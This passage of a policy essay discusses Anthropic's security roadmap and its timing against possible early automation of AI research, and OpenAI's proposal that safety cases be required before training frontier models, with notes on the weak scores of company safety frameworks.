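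Other goals were easier to declare met. Anthropic counted its extreme security goal as broadly achieved, although it had not concentrated on the physical protections that the goal originally included. It can meet another target, a policy proposal on the pace of AI development due in January 2027, either by publishing the proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

Anthropic moved the date because it shifted staff in May to its broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. Early discussions had also left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". Anthropic was comparing the lead time for the networks with the possible arrival date of powerful AI, as the readiness rule requires. By October it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, so the early estimate may have been too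 pessimistic, at least for that part of the work.

In the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the roadmap "mostly very high level" and said it had some aspirational goals on long timelines. Several of the goals are very high level. His point about long timelines looks weaker now, because most of the dates fell within a year and Anthropic reported on each one as it came due.

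A more serious problem is that Anthropic's main security goal is due in July 2027, but it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then. If the early forecast is right, though, its models could be worth stealing several months before the main security improvements are finished. The policy also recommends that the whole industry have security at roughly RAND's SL4 by the time AI reaches that capability, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 by any date.

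### Safety cases before training

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. In September it proposed that safety cases should come before further training of frontier models, the most advanced ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it.

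The proposal changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under an ordinary trigger, a company can continue until a test shows danger, but if it needs a safety case first, it has to stop until it can show that continuing is safe. Anthropic's biological tests established neither danger nor safety, so the company could have continued under the first rule but not under the second. The second rule also gives a company a commercial reason to start on safeguards early, because it can't train its next model without them.

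Before training, however, the developer has to base its case on a prediction of what the model will be able to do. Anthropic could not make this kind of prediction confidently for its scaling buffer. A developer could approve training in stages and test the model at each stage, but the case for each stage would still need a short forecast. Laboratory studies that take longer than the gap between models would either slow training down or finish too late to be used.

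Anthropic's objection to pausing alone applies here too. A company that waits for a convincing safety case may fall behind one that doesn't, so the rule would work best if it bound every leading developer. Someone would then have to judge which safety cases were good enough. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties do this for the whole industry, but says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside reviews like the ones it plans.

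Companies' safety policies also fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the median score was 18 percent. A policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. A government that wanted to require safety cases in 2028 would need to start training reviewers and agreeing on standards of evidence well before then. Otherwise, it could repeat the EU's experience, where a legal duty was due before the standards were ready.
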